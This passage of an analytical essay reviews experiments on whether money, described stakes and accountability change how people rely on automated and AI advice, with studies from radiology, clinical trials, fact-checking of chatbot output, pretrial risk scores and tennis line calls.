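Stories about health can have the same weakness. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 American adults read advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The low-risk conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and the high-risk one was about chest pain. People trusted the human nurse more, but their trust depended most on how intuitive the advice seemed. Many people already know that chest pain can be an emergency, so advice to get help may seem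 right whoever gives it. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the symptom and the advice the same and changing only what would happen if the advice were wrong.

### Simulated danger

Research on automation, such as decision aids for pilots and plant operators, has tried to make danger feel real. Hösterey, in a dissertation on trust under risk, describes a virtual-reality test developed for this purpose. Participants wear a headset and play a technician on another planet who must cross a ramp to repair a machine. Before crossing, they have to work out the state of the atmosphere and coat the ramp to protect it. With the wrong coating, the ramp cracks, and anyone who doesn't turn back in time falls. The ramp is either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* reports a separate experiment to check that the height affects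 how risky the task feels as intended.

In the first study of reliance with this test, 65 people each completed 16 repairs at a height of half a metre and 16 at 70 metres. One group had an automated system that narrowed down the possible diagnoses, so its members still had to take readings. The other group's system gave an exact diagnosis, so its members could skip the readings, although the instructions told them always to verify the system's answer. This second group checked fewer of the necessary readings at half a metre than at 70 metres, while the first group checked about the same number at both heights.

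Danger therefore made people check more, but their trust ratings were similar at both heights. People given an exact diagnosis checked less over time, but this decline was much smaller at the greater height than at the low one.

The system was always right, so more checking did not catch any mistakes, and the experiment can't show whether danger reduces overreliance. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked anything. Height made no difference to these people, so including them would have made the average effect smaller.

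Studies using simpler methods have also found that stakes can affect trust and behaviour differently. In a route-planning task by Perkins and colleagues (2010), people relied less on an automated planner when the story mentioned road hazards. Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. The warning did not generally affect their trust in an automated aid, although they reported slightly more trust when they were very busy.

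In a counting task, 16 younger and 16 older adults could accept an imperfect aid's answer or count for themselves. They relied on the aid less when mistakes cost more, and the younger adults adjusted more than the older ones. Participants reportedly relied on the aid more when checking cost less, the opposite of what the acceptance threshold predicts.

Trust ratings may also predict behaviour better when something is at stake. Chancey and colleagues (2017) told one group that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay. People followed a more reliable system more because they trusted it more, but only in this group. Hösterey found a similar pattern in virtual reality, though only for a single question about trust. A questionnaire from an experiment without stakes may therefore be a poor guide to what people would do in danger, even if they would give the same answers there.

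### Do stories and money have the same effect?

The table compares the effects of money, stories and simulated danger. It separates experiments in which the automated system was the better source from those in which people had reason to look for its mistakes.

| What researchers varied | Better or perfect system | Fallible system |
|---|---|---|
| Money | More reliance when pricing apartments, less when predicting honours | Less following of wrong advice in mazes and the film quiz, no clear improvement with hotel reviews |
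| Story | Fewer people chose the algorithm for serious decisions | Less reliance on a route planner when the story mentioned hazards |
| Simulated danger | More checking at virtual heights | Not tested in these virtual-reality experiments |

Money and descriptions of serious consequences may both make people more careful with a fallible system, but they can have opposite effects when the system is better. Performance pay made people rely more on the algorithm in the Airbnb experiment, while a story with serious consequences made people rely less on it in the experiments by Filiz and colleagues. However, the Airbnb participants were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, while the students in the Filiz experiments were choosing between an algorithm and a human expert. Someone might readily give up their own guess about rents in Vienna but still want a human expert to advise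 a company in danger.

Lyons and Stokes (2012) had participants plan a route in a military story. When an attack was more likely, participants relied more on an automated tool relative to a human adviser. But the human adviser gave no reasons, and in the high-risk version always recommended a route that contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may have been avoiding bad advice rather than human advice.

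### Worry or a sense of what one should answer

A story about a failing company may worry students, or they may think that a responsible manager would consult a human. In the follow-up by Filiz and colleagues, giving that answer cost only 10 cents on average. Similarly, people give away much more money when it is imaginary. Before choosing, the students also had to answer a control question about what failure would do to the company. This ensured that they had noticed the severity, but it may also have suggested that severity should affect their answer.

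The virtual ramp is better evidence that participants felt at risk. Participants rated it as riskier at 70 metres, and other studies have found that people's bodies react to virtual heights much as they do to real ones. The instructions to verify the diagnosis were the same at both heights, so a wish to follow them does not explain why participants checked more at 70 metres. But everyone experienced both heights, so participants might have guessed that the researchers expected them to be more careful at the greater one.

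People may also work harder because they believe a description is true. Filiz and colleagues mention an experiment by Muraven and Slessareva in which participants did better at a task after hearing that their answers would help research on Alzheimer's disease. These participants thought real patients might benefit, whereas nobody believes that a fictitious company will go bankrupt. Results from descriptions that people believe may not hold for descriptions they know are fictitious, or vice versa.

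To find out whether described stakes have the same effect as real ones, researchers would have to describe a loss to some participants and impose the same loss on others. For example, students could choose between the consultant and the program for a decision that costs a charity 10 cents or €20 if it fails. Half would only imagine the loss, and the researchers would deduct it from a real donation for the other half. Everyone would earn the same €1 for a success. If the larger loss made both halves equally reluctant to use the program, the imagined loss would have predicted the effect of real harm to others. If it affected only those who imagined it, described stakes would be misleading for this kind of decision.

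Researchers could ask another group only what a responsible person should choose. If the larger loss changed this group's answers and the choices people made when the stakes were imagined, but not the choices people made when the stakes were real, participants in the imagined version were probably answering as they thought they should.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If a story raised the share who choose the consultant from 17 to 31 per cent, as in the follow-up, and a real loss had no effect, researchers would need about 280 people in each of the four groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two effects.

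Filiz and colleagues propose a different test, in which every participant faces both a trivial and a serious decision and earns more for the serious one. This would need fewer people, but participants could easily guess its purpose. Because the pay and the described consequences would change together, the test would still not show which of them affected participants' behavior.

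## From paid experiments to medical decisions

Researchers can't make a crowd worker responsible for a patient, but they can ask doctors to repeat decisions they once made for real patients. The doctor and the images are the same both times, but the second decision has no consequences.

### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports this kind of comparison for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared their decisions about which women to call back for further tests with the decisions from the clinic. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

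Doctors may take more care when a patient depends on them, but the two settings also differed in how common cancer was. The researchers had enriched the laboratory set with cancers, as is usual in such tests. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), for example, Molins, Macià and colleagues used a set in which 30 of 200 women (15 per cent) had cancer. In actual screening, radiologists find about 2 to 2.5 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Breast imagers have the edge but general rads hold their own*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The specialists in that report called back 6.5 per cent of women, so about 4 per cent of those they called back had cancer.

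How far a radiologist should trust an AI tool's flags also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool flags 90 per cent of women with cancer and 10 per cent of healthy women. In a test set where 15 per cent of women have cancer, 61 per cent of its flags are correct. In screening, where 2.5 women per 1,000 have cancer, only about 2 per cent of its flags are correct. A radiologist who accepts most flags in the laboratory and dismisses most in the clinic may therefore be using the same judgement. Acceptance rates in a test set may differ from those in the clinic even if stakes have no effect.

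Testing radiologists at their own workplace does not seem to change their performance much. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at Australian radiologists' workplaces and found no significant difference in overall performance. But the radiologists were taking a test in both settings, and they were not randomly assigned to either.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found less sign of a laboratory effect. They had professional radiologists read old chest X-rays from Stanford University's hospital and compared their readings with the original diagnoses by the hospital's staff radiologists. The benchmark was the average opinion of five chest specialists. For the two main groups of findings, both the participants and the hospital radiologists disagreed with the specialists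 about 19 per cent of the time.

For a wider set of findings, the result depends on how hospital reports that expressed uncertainty are counted. If these reports count as positive, the hospital radiologists disagreed with the specialists in 9.0 per cent of cases and the participants in 8.6 per cent. If they count as negative, the hospital figure falls to 6.5 per cent, and the participants do clearly worse. The method may also favour the participants, because a computer program had to extract the diagnoses from the hospital's written reports, and most of its errors would count against the hospital radiologists. The five specialists also used the same on-screen form as the participants.

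### Paying radiologists for accuracy

The same experiment tested paying for accuracy among clinicians who use AI. Its 227 radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, sometimes with an AI's estimate on the screen and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI was unsure.

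Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent evidence. If the same shadow raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimates of the chance of pneumonia, the AI's estimate adds less evidence than a second opinion based on something else would.

In *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal (2022) randomly assigned some radiologists a chance to win a $120 gift card, which rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates. The comparison between radiologists with and without this bonus was preregistered. When radiologists did not have the patient's clinical history, seeing the AI's estimate moved theirs 3.3 percentage points closer to the AI's without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with the bonus. That difference alone would be unlikely to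 arise by chance, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on closeness to the AI was not significant (p = 0.17).

The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.95), and radiologists who could earn it did not spend significantly longer on each patient. Given the data, the bonus could have improved the use of AI by about 2.5 points at most, compared with an average error of 22 points.

The bonus was small relative to what radiologists earn. Agarwal and colleagues designed it so that about 30 per cent of participants would win, which makes it worth $36 on average, or 60 cents for each of the 60 patients in the most common version of the experiment. They value a radiologist's time at $3.60 a minute, so 60 cents pays for ten seconds. The reward for checking was even smaller, because someone who never checked could also win. For a radiologist who needed another minute to check the AI's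 estimate, the bonus was only a token amount, so the null result is weak evidence about what a large payment would do.

One group of 33 radiologists, from a hospital company in Vietnam, received no payment. Their probability estimates were nearly as accurate as those of the paid radiologists, but their recommendations on treatment or follow-up matched the specialists' opinion 68 per cent of the time, compared with 76 and 79 per cent in the two paid groups. The unpaid radiologists also recommended treatment or follow-up more often, so the gap may reflect local habits rather than a lack of motivation.

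### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Expertise does not prevent overreliance in the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

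*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, half of them got error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower in the second group.

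AI-Rx calls this a problem of neurobiology, but doctors who had nothing at stake may have just been saving themselves work. The comparison also exaggerates how much the wrong advice misled them, because the other group had good advice on every case and part of the gap comes from that help.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that avoids this problem because it also measured their unaided accuracy. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that level. The review adds that clinicians defer to AI more when its advice is harder to verify, as crowd workers did in the maze experiments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance when the AI makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient.

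Doctors can ignore good advice too. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. None of these experiments varied the stakes, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

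### Acceptance and rejection with real patients

A study can involve real patients without giving clinicians real stakes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two Nigerian clinics examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated every patient independently, so the health workers' plans did not affect the patients' care.

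The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, yet they said the model had helped them provide better care for 95 per cent of patients.

Whether they used the advice well depends on who judges. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors who read only the written records found errors in 63 per cent of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. Doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of 4 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have understood long-term risks better, or that the doctors on site knew what treatment would work for the patient in front of them. Experiments with written cases are judged only by people who have not met the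 patient, so they may find benefits that a doctor who has met the patient would not see.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a trial with real stakes in Kenya from April to July 2025, which they describe in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to receive automatic comments from a language model. Nobody offered the officers incentives to use the model. Experts then reviewed 1,000 of its most severe alerts and judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate.

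The clinical officers followed 19.5 per cent of these alerts fully, 57.3 per cent partly and 23.2 per cent not at all. Even if every alert they followed fully was sound, they still failed to follow at least 723 other sound alerts fully. Underreliance was therefore far more common than overreliance. But the sample had only 42 bad alerts, too few to show whether responsibility for a patient makes clinicians better at catching wrong advice.

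Radiologists in an American hospital system accepted far more of their tool's advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans from before and after the introduction of an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the tool's positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the positive findings in the first year and 12 per cent by the second. This may be because they learned the tool was good or because they stopped checking it. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

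Some of this agreement may not be reliance, because alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. The researchers also had no independent diagnosis for each scan, so they could not tell how many of the accepted findings were wrong.

| Study | What clinicians did | Did their decisions affect patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rated 20 to 46% of mammograms correctly after wrong advice | No |
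| Agarwal and colleagues | Moved about 18% closer to the AI's estimates | No |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Followed about a third of recommendations | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Followed 19.5% of severe alerts fully and 57.3% partly | Yes |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Agreed with 84% of positive findings and 97% of negative ones | Yes |

Predictions based on the mammogram experiment would have overestimated deference in Kenya, and predictions based on the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues might have overestimated how long the American radiologists would resist their tool. But the measures, tools and clinicians all differ, so these contrasts can't show the effect of the stakes. Another trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help.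 The paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot, but the notes would also have been the same if the doctors already agreed with it.

No study seems to have tested the same clinicians with the same AI tool both in the laboratory and in practice. A hospital could run such a test by asking radiologists to reread some of their own scans several months later, with the original AI findings and the usual proportion of scans showing clots. If they accepted more wrong findings the second time, the lack of consequences would be a likely reason.

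### Which stakes a bonus can imitate

A bonus for accuracy can imitate how doctors weigh one kind of mistake against another. Agarwal and colleagues inferred these weights from the probabilities at which radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up. For the two main groups of findings, the median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, and so recommended action above a probability of about 33 per cent. This threshold ranged from 21 to 56 per cent for the middle half of radiologists. Because the bonus depended only on their probabilities, the radiologists seem to have brought their concern for patients into the experiment.

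A crowd worker who earns 5 cents for every correct diagnosis should choose "disease" only when the probability of disease is above 50 per cent. Researchers could lower the threshold to 33 per cent by making a missed disease cost the worker twice as much as a false alarm. But the worker would still know that no patient could be hurt, as in Johnson's task with the invented bone disease.

Workload is easier to imitate. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues recruited through teleradiology companies were paid a fixed amount per reading, so, like crowd workers, they earned more per hour if they hurried. A little extra effort may affect clinicians' behaviour too. The Nigerian health workers reported an error by the language model in only 0.5 per cent of cases, possibly because reporting one meant writing an explanation, but 56 per cent of the workers said at the end that it had made errors.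 However, a bonus doesn't reflect everything that is lost when a doctor takes longer, because a minute spent checking one patient's scan may keep another patient waiting.

Busier radiologists might also accept more AI findings. The average number of lung scans per radiologist in the American hospital system rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, but these scans must be only a small part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists rejected 18.5 per cent of positive findings on day shifts and 15.4 per cent on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance.

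Legal liability could push doctors in either direction. Suppose a radiologist loses 8 points for an unnecessary diagnosis and 50 for a missed clot, or 100 if the AI had flagged the clot and a lawyer can prove this in court. Without a flag, the radiologist should diagnose a clot if its probability is above 8 / (8 + 50) = 14 per cent. After a flag, the threshold falls to 8 / (8 + 100) = 7 per cent. A radiologist who has seen the flag and still thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a clot would accept the flag for legal reasons alone. If courts instead punished doctors for following a wrong flag, and the radiologist then lost 30 points for an unnecessary diagnosis and 50 for a missed clot, the threshold after a flag would be 30 / (30 + 50) = 38 per cent.

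An ordinary accuracy bonus creates neither pressure, because it pays the same whether or not the answer agrees with the AI. Researchers could imitate the first pressure by deducting more for mistakes that go against the AI's advice, although losing a dollar is much less serious than being sued. There is very little evidence on liability itself. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention it as a possible reason radiologists came to agree with the tool more often, but they did not measure it.

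A bonus can partly imitate concern for one's reputation. Agarwal and colleagues told radiologists that they could win the gift card if their answers were close to the average of other radiologists' answers, which gave them a reason not to stand out. In a hospital, however, colleagues can see who signed a report, and a mistake can damage a doctor's reputation for years. Such pressure might help explain why the radiologists who reread mammograms had differed less from one another in the clinic.

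### What crowd studies can support in medicine

Crowd studies, including those that describe medical emergencies to lay people, can reasonably support these claims:

- Wrong AI advice can make people give up answers they would otherwise have got right. Dratsch and colleagues found this among radiologists, and the simulated study of 223 health professionals also found that wrong advice did harm.
- People often combine AI advice badly with what they already know. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that participants gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found the same among radiologists.
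- A display that makes mistakes easier to see is worth testing with clinicians, since both they and crowd workers defer more when advice is hard to check.

They cannot establish the following:

- How often clinicians will accept a tool's advice. Clinical officers in Kenya fully followed about a fifth of severe alerts, while American radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of positive findings and changed their behaviour within two years.
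- Whether responsibility for patients makes clinicians better at catching wrong advice. The mammogram comparison did not involve AI, the $120 bonus was small for radiologists, and the Kenyan sample contained few bad alerts.
- How the threat of a lawsuit changes reliance. None of the clinical studies varied it.
- Whether patients will be healthier. In the Kenyan trial, the language model improved clinical officers' notes, but treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with it and 2.0 per cent without it, with no significant difference after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer.

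## From paid experiments to human oversight

Human oversight means that a person checks an AI system's output and can reject it. The overseer may be a rater who marks a chatbot's statements as true or false, or a judge who sees a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An overseer who overrelies on the system lets its mistakes through. Many policies assume that overseers will catch these mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises this assumption.

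### A bonus for checking a chatbot's facts

Google DeepMind's experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* come closest to testing whether money improves oversight. Prolific workers read sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and judged whether each was accurate, searching the web if they wished. An AI fact-checker judged the same 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for the workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and the workers did better. These are the sentences an organisation would most want people to check, and the results below cover only them.

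Separate groups of workers saw different parts of the AI's work. The first two columns of figures show how often three of these groups were right without a bonus, both when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The 45 per cent is calculated from the other figures.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All, no bonus | All, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
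| Its web searches and selected evidence | 79% | 64% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Its evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

Other groups saw only the searches, only the verdict, a verdict with a confidence score, or two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. None of these groups was significantly more accurate than workers without AI.

Everyone earned an hourly wage. Workers in the bonus groups received an extra hour's wage if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80 per cent right. The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three groups, and it did not reduce overreliance. Among workers without AI, it raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI misjudged from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent, though the gain was barely significant (p = 0.049). Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict remained far less accurate on these sentences,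 and the bonus did not narrow the gap. The bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment also did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

Workers took longer per sentence when they could earn the bonus, so they must have had some effort to spare without it. They may still have been trying hard without the bonus, since they earned nothing extra for speed, and the instructions explained why fact-checking matters and asked for quality over quantity.

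The bonus could double an hour's pay, but it was hard to earn. Workers in these experiments rated about 14 sentences an hour. If the researchers judged each hour separately, someone who was right 67 per cent of the time had about an 11 per cent chance of the bonus, and someone who was right 80 per cent of the time had about a 45 per cent chance. In that case, the rule also rewarded slow work. The less accurate worker could raise the chance from 11 to 36 per cent by rating only six sentences in the hour, because a lucky streak is more likely over fewer sentences.

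The bonus did not help workers with AI catch more of its mistakes, perhaps because the AI's reasoning was persuasive and they spent their extra time reading it instead of looking for other evidence. This seems more likely than that effort could not expose the mistakes, since workers without AI seem to have found more of them when they could earn a bonus. Practice helped too, and in a later round workers without AI got 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences right. The study did not test whether persuasive reasoning was the cause, and the groups with both AI help and a bonus worked a week later than the others. Still, workers who saw the evidence without the AI's reasoning and verdict got 64 per cent of the AI's mistakes right instead of about 45 per cent.

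### Having to justify a decision

An organisation can also encourage care by making overseers explain their decisions. Psychologists call the pressure to justify a judgement "accountability", as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Accountability doesn't require payment, but someone who cannot explain a mistake may lose the respect of colleagues or even a job.

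People could monitor automation much better than they do. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks for about an hour in return for course credit. Half had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the gauges were always right.

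These students underrated the aid: they thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They responded correctly to more events overall than students without the aid (89 against 84 out of 100), so relying on it was mostly sensible. But they seem to have stopped watching the gauges closely.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants made fewer of these mistakes when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites this and one other study as evidence that accountability can improve performance. What people have to answer for probably matters, because an overseer who must explain every delay has a reason to check less.

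In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. This may be because most pilots already felt a sense of responsibility from their job. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

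In a more recent experiment, reported in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half expected to have to justify their strategy. This half took longer to decide, shared more and did worse individually, while their AI partners did better. The task did not involve catching the AI's mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about overreliance.

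Accountability can also make people reject good advice. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) cite two experiments on this in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations because of how they would look to others, even though nobody's opinion affected their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. As with clinicians' liability, the effect depends on whether people expect more blame for following the AI or for rejecting it.

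### Crowd workers and judges with the same kind of score

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave 554 Mechanical Turk workers a similar task. Each worker read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released. About half also saw a computer's risk score. Workers earned $2 plus up to 8 cents per defendant under the quadratic rule, which pays most on average when workers report the probabilities they believe.

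The score's influence was 0.61 on a scale like the weight of advice, so workers gave it more weight than their own judgement. It improved their predictions, but these were still less accurate than the score alone. Workers also couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be.

The bonus gave workers little reason to find out. At each group's average accuracy, 25 predictions earned $1.51 without the score and $1.57 with it. Copying the score every time would have earned $1.61. A worker who wrongly overrode the score throughout the task therefore lost only a few cents.

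Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, repeated the test with 1,156 workers and five ways of presenting the score, including an explanation and feedback after every case. None of the five led workers to rely on the score more when it was more accurate. Workers could again earn at most $2 for their 40 predictions. In this sample, 32.3 per cent of the defendants missed court or were arrested again, so a worker who answered "30 per cent" for everyone would have earned about $1.56 on average, compared with the actual average of about $1.54.

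Other experiments with this payment rule have the same problem. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), workers could earn up to $3 for 50 predictions about defendants. The average bonus was $2.31, while answering "50 per cent" every time would have guaranteed $2.25.

Real judges have often gone against the scores. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk tool, which recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants. According to the evidence that Green and Chen review, the share of defendants actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back towards its original level. Judges in Virginia also often overrode a tool's recommendations for release and relied on it less over time. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) documents judges' resistance to another tool, which predicts reoffending. Overall, risk scores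 have had at most modest effects on release and sentencing decisions, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026).

The crowd workers predicted what a defendant would do, while judges also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. So if judges follow risk scores less than crowd workers do, the reason may not be that a judge's mistake could lead to a crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that judges consider other concerns besides the risks that such scores predict. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk at 20 per cent and recommends release. A judge who fully accepts this estimate but releases only people with a risk below 10 per cent will override the recommendation while relying completely on the prediction.

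Fear of blame may explain some of this caution. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when the judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Albright (2026) in which recommendations for leniency affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. This fits the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if something goes wrong. An accuracy bonus doesn't give crowd workers the same need for protection.

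Overrides can also be a sign of good oversight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This shows that failures among crowd workers need not carry over to people who do the job, though the staff may have succeeded because they knew the work and had information from the calls, not because the stakes made them more careful.

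### Officials whom a machine corrects in public

In tennis the roles are reversed, and a machine checks people. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed. Almog and colleagues studied how officials responded to this risk of public correction. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so the study measures what professionals do when others can see their mistakes rather than how much they rely on the system.

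Hawk-Eye had recorded some tennis tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare 109 men's matches without challenges with 589 that had them. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" 8.6 percentage points more often once players could challenge. When it landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 percentage points less often.

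A likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and players may dispute that decision too. Officials also tended to avoid repeating the mistake Hawk-Eye had just corrected, and they adjusted more after a wrong "out" call.

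The possibility of being corrected by a machine did not make officials careless. For balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower when players could challenge calls, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials also could not count on being corrected, since players successfully challenged only 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls and 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls.

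However, tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift from one mistake to the other was about a third smaller and could be due to chance. They also can't tell whether officials were embarrassed, learned from the corrections or wanted to avoid arguments. But they cite two 2026 studies that also found that baseball umpires adjusted their calls under a similar challenge system.

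Changing the consequences may likewise affect which mistakes people make when they oversee AI, as well as how many. If an employer blames a reviewer far more for approving a harmful chatbot answer than for blocking a harmless one, the reviewer will probably let fewer harmful answers through but block more harmless ones. A bonus that treats both mistakes alike would not produce this shift.

### Rare mistakes, long shifts and pressure for speed

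Participants in reliance experiments usually see many AI mistakes. The AI was wrong about 40 per cent of the time on the sentences in the bonus test and about 20 per cent of the time in the maze experiments. A person who oversees a good system may see one mistake in 100 outputs, which greatly weakens the incentive to check.

Suppose a 30-second check costs 10 cents of someone's time and finds 80 per cent of mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, checking them all costs $10 and catches 24 mistakes, at about 42 cents each. If it is wrong in only one, checking all 100 catches 0.8 mistakes on average, at $12.50 each. An ordinary accuracy bonus gives people little reason to check for such rare mistakes, because someone who earns 5 cents per right answer and approves everything still gets $4.95 of a possible $5. Paying only for rejected mistakes would encourage people to reject correct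 outputs too. An organisation could instead plant known mistakes among the outputs and pay overseers for finding them, provided they can't tell the planted ones from the rest.

Another solution is to send people only the cases in which the AI is unsure. Google DeepMind's researchers raised accuracy from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent by keeping the AI's confident verdicts and having workers judge the rest with the help of its evidence. But the AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked. More than half of its mistakes therefore went unchecked.

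Human oversight also lasts longer than a paid experiment. Half of the workers in the first experiment by Green and Chen finished within 12 minutes, while a content reviewer may do the same job every day for years. Whether reliance will rise or fall over time is hard to predict. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia came to rely less on risk scores, while the American radiologists who looked for blood clots came to accept more of their tool's findings.

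Employers may also reward speed. Suppose a reviewer earns 20 cents per item, and checking an item carefully takes a minute while skimming it takes half a minute. The reviewer would earn $24 an hour by skimming and $12 by checking carefully. If one item in 100 contains a mistake, and careful checking finds 80 per cent of mistakes while skimming finds none, an hour of careful checking catches about 0.48 mistakes. A bonus would have to be $25 per mistake found to make up for the lost income. Google DeepMind's raters did not face this choice because they earned an hourly wage, so a bonus may have a very different effect on reviewers who have to meet a quota.

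When an overseer misses a mistake, the people harmed are usually strangers to the overseer. An experiment could make a real donation depend on each decision, but that would still be a poor substitute for having a defendant's freedom or a child's safety at stake.

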